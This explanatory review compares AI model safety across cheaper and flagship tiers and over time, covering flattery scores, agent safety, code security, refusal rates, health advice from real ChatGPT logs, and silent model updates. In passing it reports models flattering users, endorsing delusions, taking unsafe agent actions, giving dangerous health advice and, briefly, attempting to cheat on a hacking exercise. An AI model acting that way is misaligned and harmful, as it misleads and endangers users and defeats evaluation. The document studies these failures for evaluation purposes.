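Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each response three times, from 1 for a neutral reply or an appropriate refusal to 5 for enthusiastic support of a false or harmful claim. In one prompt, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and a reply that called the user a visionary scored 5. Keough used a scale because a model can refuse a request and still flatter the user. Whether the model refused accounted for only 29% of the variation in flattery scores.

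| Generation | Pro (flagship) | Flash (cheaper) | Pro − Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | No Pro model | 1.43 | |
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 | +0.23 |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 | −0.06 |

In generation 2.5, the flagship flattered users more than the cheaper model did. In generation 3.0, the cheaper model flattered users more, but only by 0.06. (The last column uses unrounded averages, and the 3.0 Pro score combines two versions of the model.) Flash's score worsened by 0.28 in the first update, then improved by about two-thirds of that amount in the second.

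The difference between the tiers changed from 0.23 in the earlier generation to −0.06 in the later one, a change of −0.29. Keough's test of that change, called an interaction test, gives an F statistic of 18.29 with 1 and 6,486 degrees of freedom, and a p-value of about 0.00002. Because the test concerns a single change, F is the square of a z-like statistic, which here is about 4.3.

The first version of the paper reported a weaker result (F = 5.24, p = 0.022). Keough had included generation 2.0, which had no Pro model and so no difference between tiers to compare with later generations. The corrected test leaves generation 2.0 out.

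The new test has problems too. Its 6,490 responses are all those from generations 2.5 and 3.0, so they must include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the averages above leave out. It also treats the responses as independent, although the same prompts recur throughout. Keough estimates that the full set of 8,830 responses carries only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and that the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. Standard errors that large would reduce the interaction test's z to 1.9 and raise its p-value to 0.06. This correction is probably too large, because each model answered the same prompts. A prompt-by-prompt test would settle the matter. Keough ran one for the differences between generations and still found them, but did not run one for the tiers.

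Which tier did better also depended on what the user wanted. When users demanded praise and the model had no extra instruction, the cheaper model did better in both generations. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 2.64, against 3.19 and 3.29 for the two 3.0 Pro versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.66, against 4.15 for 2.5 Pro (lower is better).

The scores need some caution. The judge was one of the eight models under test, and it received the lowest average score. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, was more lenient by about the same amount in every generation, which suggests that the first judge did not favour its own. The human check is weak because the five raters included Keough and three relatives, and their ratings correlated with the judge's flattery scores at only 0.23. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and Keough did not control for length, so a model could look more flattering just because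 it wrote more.

### Lower ability or lower safety

A cheaper model can do worse on a safety test because it is less able to do the task (a capability gap) or because it more often does the unsafe thing when it is able to act (a safety gap). Low ability can also hide a safety gap, because a weak model can't do much harm.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, distinguish safety from incapability in AI agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments at which an agent's next action could be harmful. In one, the user has asked for a song, but playing it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does no harm, but it has not shown good judgement.

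| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing relevant | Unsafe share of relevant actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33% |

The small AutoGLM had a slightly lower overall rate of unsafe actions than Gemini, but when it did something relevant, it was more than twice as likely to choose the unsafe option. The two models come from different companies, so this is not a comparison of tiers, but a tester could misjudge a cheaper tier in the same way. If an update let AutoGLM always do something relevant but didn't improve its choices, its unsafe rate could rise from under 10% to about a third.

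In the code study, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost as many working programs as V4 Pro, but fewer of them were secure, which is a safety gap. GLM 4.7 Flash wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones than GLM 4.7, by similar amounts, and Santos de Moura and colleagues describe it as weaker overall, not less secure in particular.

That description is too favourable to GLM 4.7 Flash. Suppose a flagship produces 90 working programs out of 100, 70 of them secure, and a cheaper model produces 60, 40 of them secure. Both have a gap of 20 points, but 22% of the flagship's working programs are insecure, compared with 33% of the cheaper model's. GLM 4.7 Flash likewise has a gap no narrower than its flagship's and fewer working programs, so each working program is more likely to be insecure. A tester should report both the gap and the insecure share of working programs.

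Even that share is not a perfectly fair comparison, because the weaker model's working programs will tend to come from easier tasks than the stronger model's. The tester can check whether this affects the result by repeating the comparison on only the tasks that both models solved.

In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) scored chat models separately on harmful compliance and helpfulness. Ten models each received 84 prompts, and AI judges from other companies rated the replies. All scores below run from 0 to 1. Harmful compliance is 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise depends on how specific, usable and convincing the harmful content is. Redirection measures how well the model offers a safe alternative when it refuses an unsafe request.

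| Model | Harmful compliance (lower is better) | Helpfulness on safe prompts | Redirection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.012 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.024 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.021 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two small GPT-5 models complied very little with harmful requests, and less than GPT-5.5 did. They were also much less helpful on safe prompts, but no model refused any of those prompts, so the difference in helpfulness looks like a capability gap.

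Eslamimehr combines harmful compliance, helpfulness, redirection and needless refusals into one "guardrail score". GPT-5 scored 0.96 and GPT-5 nano 0.84, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010 after correction). Harmful compliance contributes only 0.004 of the 0.119 difference, while helpfulness contributes 0.049 and redirection 0.067. A reader who saw only the overall score would probably conclude that GPT-5 nano is less safe.

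However, the study can't rule out a safety gap. Only 449 of 1,588 attempts to judge a reply succeeded, leaving 30 to 47 judged replies per model. Claude Haiku's perfect record on harmful requests comes from at most 30 replies, so by the rule of three its true rate of harmful answers could be 10% or more. OpenAI's models ran at minimal reasoning effort, and each model answered each prompt only once.

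### Are cheaper models systematically weaker?

One reading of the evidence is that cheaper tiers are generally less safe, and that exceptions such as Gemini 3.7 Flash are unusual or accidental. Apart from the code study, the best support for this reading comes from biology. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users: 249 on the most dangerous topics and 149 on research that could be misused. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the time, GPT-5 nano 59.6% and GPT-5 mini 46.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused far less often than the larger Claude models. Differences as large as those between the GPT-5 models would be statistically significant even on the set of 149 prompts.

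Refusing a direct request takes less skill than writing secure code, so a capability gap is a less convincing explanation here. But refusal rates do not follow price, since nano was cheaper than mini and refused more. Haiku's results also depend heavily on the measure. It had a perfect score on harmful compliance in SAGE, partly because Eslamimehr scored replies on their harmful content. A refusal rate also counts a vague or useless answer as a failure, and a small model may give more of those.

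The other reading is that whether the cheaper tier is less safe depends on the behaviour, the model family and the date. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) argue for this in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, where they planted misleading tools among the ones an AI agent could use. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose these tools slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.1% of calls against 4.9%), and GPT-4.1, which they class as mid-tier, chose them more often than any flagship.

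Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion. The intervals for the two Gemini models overlap almost completely. GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-5.2 (31% against 18%), but it belongs to an older generation, so age may matter as much as tier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse than the flagship Opus 4.8 (3.4% against 1.0%), and two small open models were among the worst three. These results fit the first reading at least as well as the second.

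Research on model size gives mixed results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between size and resistance to attack. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and distilled DeepSeek families. In the hospital robot study, Nakao and Takemoto found that size and release date together explained almost all the differences between families. They compared only four families and call this result suggestive. Llama was a counterexample in their data, as its violation rates stayed high even at 70 billion parameters.

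The choice of behaviour probably explains much of the disagreement. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with models' general ability, so a cheaper model will usually look less safe on those tests. It also found that more capable models tended to flatter users more. Gemini 2.5 fits both patterns, since the cheaper Flash wrote less secure code than Pro but flattered users less. OpenAI's own tests also fit, with GPT-5.6 Luna writing less secure code than Sol but trying to cheat on a hacking exercise a third as often.

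The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, though cheaper models are at a disadvantage on behaviours that take skill. For code security, the disadvantage averages about 2 points with one attempt across the 11 pairs. A buyer who knows nothing else about two models from the same family should expect the cheaper one to write slightly less secure code, but has no good reason to expect more flattery from it. All these tests use prompts that researchers wrote or selected, whereas *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) tracks OpenAI's mini models in real conversations.

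The differences between model families are larger than the average difference between tiers. Among the newest flagships, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, was at 19%, which is worse than Sol but better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

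## What records of real use show

Records of real conversations can show how often two models fail their users, which a test with chosen prompts can't. But a fair comparison is easier with chosen prompts, because in real use nobody controls which users reach which model, what they ask or when.

### Health conversations in four countries

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, published in October 2026, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella used a crowdwork platform to pay 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and donate their complete chat histories. A script on each user's computer first removed names, email addresses and other personal details. The histories run from December 2022 to February 2026 and include which model answered. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

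Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the health replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ratings were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the reply included safeguards such as advice to see a doctor. Each conversation was given the score of its lowest-rated reply, and those scoring 3 or below were counted as high-risk. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion. In another, it gave a pregnant user specific drug doses without telling her to consult anyone.

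The high-risk share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, which suggests that Gemini raised few false alarms. That check did not cover dangerous replies that Gemini had not flagged, and the study measured risk, not whether anyone came to harm. The share also depends on how much information the grader has. When Gemini rescored 5,657 conversations using a health profile drawn from each user's earlier chats, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%.

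Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then compared models, using the 14,420 health conversations in which only one major model had answered.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The high-risk rate rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost level. GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but it answered only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

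GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of any model in every country, at 30.1% to 40.6%, compared with 19.0% to 24.3% for GPT-5. The earlier GPT-4o mini answered enough conversations for a comparison only in India and Brazil, where its rate was lower than GPT-5 mini's. At face value, the cheaper GPT-5 mini was less safe than both the flagship GPT-5 and its own predecessor.

### A difference between groups of conversations

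When two models answer the same prompts, a tester can attribute a significant result in a two-proportion test to the models. In the ChatGPT records, each model answered different questions from different users, so a significant result shows only that the two groups of conversations differ, not that the models caused the difference.

Differences in the kinds of questions users ask could alone produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Gemini flagged 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions, but only 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. Two equally safe models might each have a high-risk rate of 40% on the first kind and 10% on the second. If the first kind makes up 80% of the mini model's conversations and 40% of the flagship's, their overall rates are 34% and 22%. With 500 conversations for each model, the two-proportion test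 gives a z of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00002. This would wrongly suggest that the mini model is less safe, and more data would make that conclusion look more certain.

The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for topic and country, so the mix of topics and countries is not the whole explanation. But the topics are broad, and a question about a blocked nose is in the same category as one about chest pain.

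Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. If each reply has a 4% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five replies has an 18% chance of a flag and one with ten has a 34% chance. A model that kept people talking for twice as long would look much worse even if its individual replies were no more dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations and fewer refusals among the possible reasons for the rise.

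They also name two confounders, outside factors that differ between the groups:

- **Date.** Newer models answered later conversations, and over three years people may have started to trust ChatGPT with more serious problems.
- **Self-selection.** The people who end up on a mini model are not a random sample. If they mostly get there after using up an allowance of the flagship, for example, heavy users will supply a large share of the mini model's conversations.

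To limit differences between users, the researchers looked at 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The high-risk share of their conversations was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. This makes a change in users a less likely explanation for the rise, but it doesn't rule out an effect of timing, since the same person may have had a more serious problem by the time GPT-5.1 arrived. If the percentages pool everyone's conversations, heavy users also count for more. Someone with fifty risky conversations on GPT-5.1 and one on GPT-5 would raise the GPT-5.1 rate much more than the GPT-5 rate. Averaging each user's change would avoid this.

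The paper has no such comparison for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so its evidence about tiers is weaker than its evidence about updates. The data are also limited because all the health conversations come from 754 people. They contributed a median of five each but an average of about 21, so a few heavy users supplied much of the total. For this reason, the researchers treat their p-values as rough indications and claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. Similarly, the records show only that conversations with GPT-5 mini contained high-risk advice more often, not whether the model was the reason.

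A company with its own chatbot can measure the effect of switching models by randomly assigning each customer to the old or the new model, then comparing the two groups with each customer counted as one unit. Random assignment means that topics, dates and kinds of user differ between the groups only by chance.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Sorting conversations by model name works only if the name always refers to the same model. Chen and colleagues called for continuous monitoring in 2023 after comparing dated snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In several newer studies, a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same.

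*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusions. An AI model played a troubled user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, the GPT-5 chat model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October, a model with the same name showed roughly the opposite ratio.

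A change in the grader or the simulated user could have caused this reversal, but GPT-4o went through the same two rounds and scored about the same in both. A real change in the GPT-5 model is therefore the most likely explanation, though the August results came from an earlier project and the set-up may have differed slightly. Kaplan notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that OpenAI could use the same name for updated versions of the model.

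Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface that developers' software uses, as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more harmful behaviour than the API. A tester should therefore use the same interface as the people the test is meant to protect.

With only two test dates, nobody can tell when a change happened or whether it lasted. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers tested chatbots twice a day and found at least three changes that lasted for several days:

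- On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as August 2026 instead of January. Its judgments changed on exactly those days.
- Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5.
- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its answers stayed different for the rest of it.

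A model's statement about its own cutoff is weak evidence by itself, but the matching dates suggest that some users briefly got a different model or different hidden instructions. A customer who tested Sonnet 5 once a month would probably have missed the change, or might have caught it and assumed it was permanent.

A model's behaviour may change even under a name that the provider describes as fixed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that a Claude 4.6 model behaved differently between June and August under the same identifier. Anthropic states in its documentation that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that this promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, for instance, Anthropic redeployed a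 different model, Fable 5, with the same weights but a new safety filter. Users could therefore get different answers without Anthropic breaking its promise.

The tester's own software is another possible cause of a change in behaviour. Huang also examined the text that command-line programs add to the requests they send. If an update to such a program changes that text, the model receives a different prompt even though the tester typed the same one.

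Huang repeated identical prompts about moral dilemmas to three models after days or weeks, which gives an idea of how much ordinary variation to expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. Even so, Luna's average position showed no detectable drift, moving by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to +0.026. On a related measure, however, the result for one dilemma moved by 0.17, so a tester who relied on that dilemma alone could have reported a change in the model.

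### A suspected silent update to GPT-4o

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) inferred an unannounced update from eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. In each run, one model answered tasks in various styles, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the program then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured "coupling", or how much preferences learned on one kind of task change those learned later on another. A value of 0 means no effect, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong.

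The May runs averaged 1.18, and none was below 0.74. All eight June runs were exactly 0. Both batches requested the same dated GPT-4o snapshot, and Liu calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation".

Chance can't explain the result, but a significance test can't distinguish a changed model from a broken experiment. Exact zeros are suspicious because the program picks styles at random, so even a judge with no preferences should leave small differences between one stage of a run and the next. The program would produce eight exact zeros if it never updated its preferences, perhaps because GPT-4o's verdicts came back empty or in a format the program couldn't read.

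In the same paper, 97% of runs also gave zero with DeepSeek as the judge, and 83% did with one Qwen model, which an update by OpenAI can't explain. Liu also discarded a separate GPT-4o result because its zeros were a data artefact. The strongest evidence against an update is that strong coupling returned on 27 June, when Liu requested the same snapshot through a different service. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks.

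The original runs went through a proxy, a third party that passes requests to OpenAI. The proxy could have returned errors or substituted another model. A fault in the proxy or in the experiment's code fits the evidence better than an update to GPT-4o, although OpenAI may have temporarily changed how it served the model. Reading the raw June replies, and sending a few of the same requests directly to OpenAI that day, would have helped tell these explanations apart.

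### How long an audit result stays valid

Facchini tested whether an audit still described a model one year later. AI models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts in September 2026. A third run five weeks later showed how much the results vary over a short period.

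Founders from elite universities got more money each time, but their advantage shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant after the strictest correction. The elite advantage barely changed in the five-week rerun, so ordinary variation is unlikely to have caused the overall change.

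This study has weaknesses too. The 2025 records don't show which model actually answered, and Facchini formed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The cause is also unknown. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider serves the same model differently, from product drift, where the model's name starts to refer to another model or stops working.

Product drift occurred in a cheaper tier on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but customers' software kept working under the old name. From that day, audits of Gemini 3.7 Flash no longer described the model those customers received.

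Facchini concludes that there is no way to be sure how long an audit result will stay valid, because the provider decides when the model changes. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but no provider in the study promises a year's notice before it retires a model.

| Provider | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice for a model in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
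| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None retired yet |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, host of DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. None of the providers' contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

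The direction of a result may stay the same after its size has changed. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of the main comparison, across five providers, so Facchini suggests auditing whole lines of models for shared tendencies. This makes sense for a bias that many models may learn from similar training data, but it is less promising for resistance to attack, which fell and then rose again between generations of Gemma.

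An audit that tracks one fixed measure can also miss a bias that has shifted to another. Among the founders that DeepSeek's models chose to fund, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403 between the old model and its successor. An auditor who tracked only these amounts would have reported an improvement, even though the gap between elite and other founders in the share who got any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

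### A monitoring routine for users

Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed version where one exists, record which model answered each request, and treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to repeat the audit. Combined with the lessons of the other studies, this suggests a routine that a small team could run:

1. Write a fixed set of prompts based on the team's own use, with both harmful and harmless requests. Keep the wording, settings and grading rule the same.
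2. Run the set on several days before relying on the model. This extends the null test to variation between days.
3. Repeat it on a schedule, and whenever the provider announces a change. Save the date, the requested name, the model name in the response, the settings, the full prompt and the raw reply.
4. Run a frozen reference model alongside it, with the same software and grader.
5. If the results move, repeat the test the same day and read the replies that changed.

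The best reference is an open model that the team runs on its own hardware, because no provider can alter it. A dated snapshot from a provider is next best, though the GPT-4.1 results show that it may not be perfectly stable. If the reference changes at the same time as the model under test, the team should first suspect its own software or its grader. GPT-4o happened to serve as a reference in this way in the delusion study. A reference is less useful if requests to it take a different route from requests to the model under test, because it would not reveal a faulty proxy like the one that may have affected Liu's runs.

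The last step needs to be quick because some of the changes in Claude lasted only days. A weekly check at the 5% level will also produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and an immediate rerun with extra prompts will rule out most of them.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the model changes its answers by chance. If a model did so as often as Luna did on the moral dilemmas, the formula for a matched non-inferiority test would give about 360 prompts to rule out a worsening of 5 percentage points, and about 2,200 to rule out one of 2 points. A team that can run only 50 prompts can still detect a reversal like the one in GPT-5's chat model, but it shouldn't treat a month with no detected change as evidence that nothing changed.
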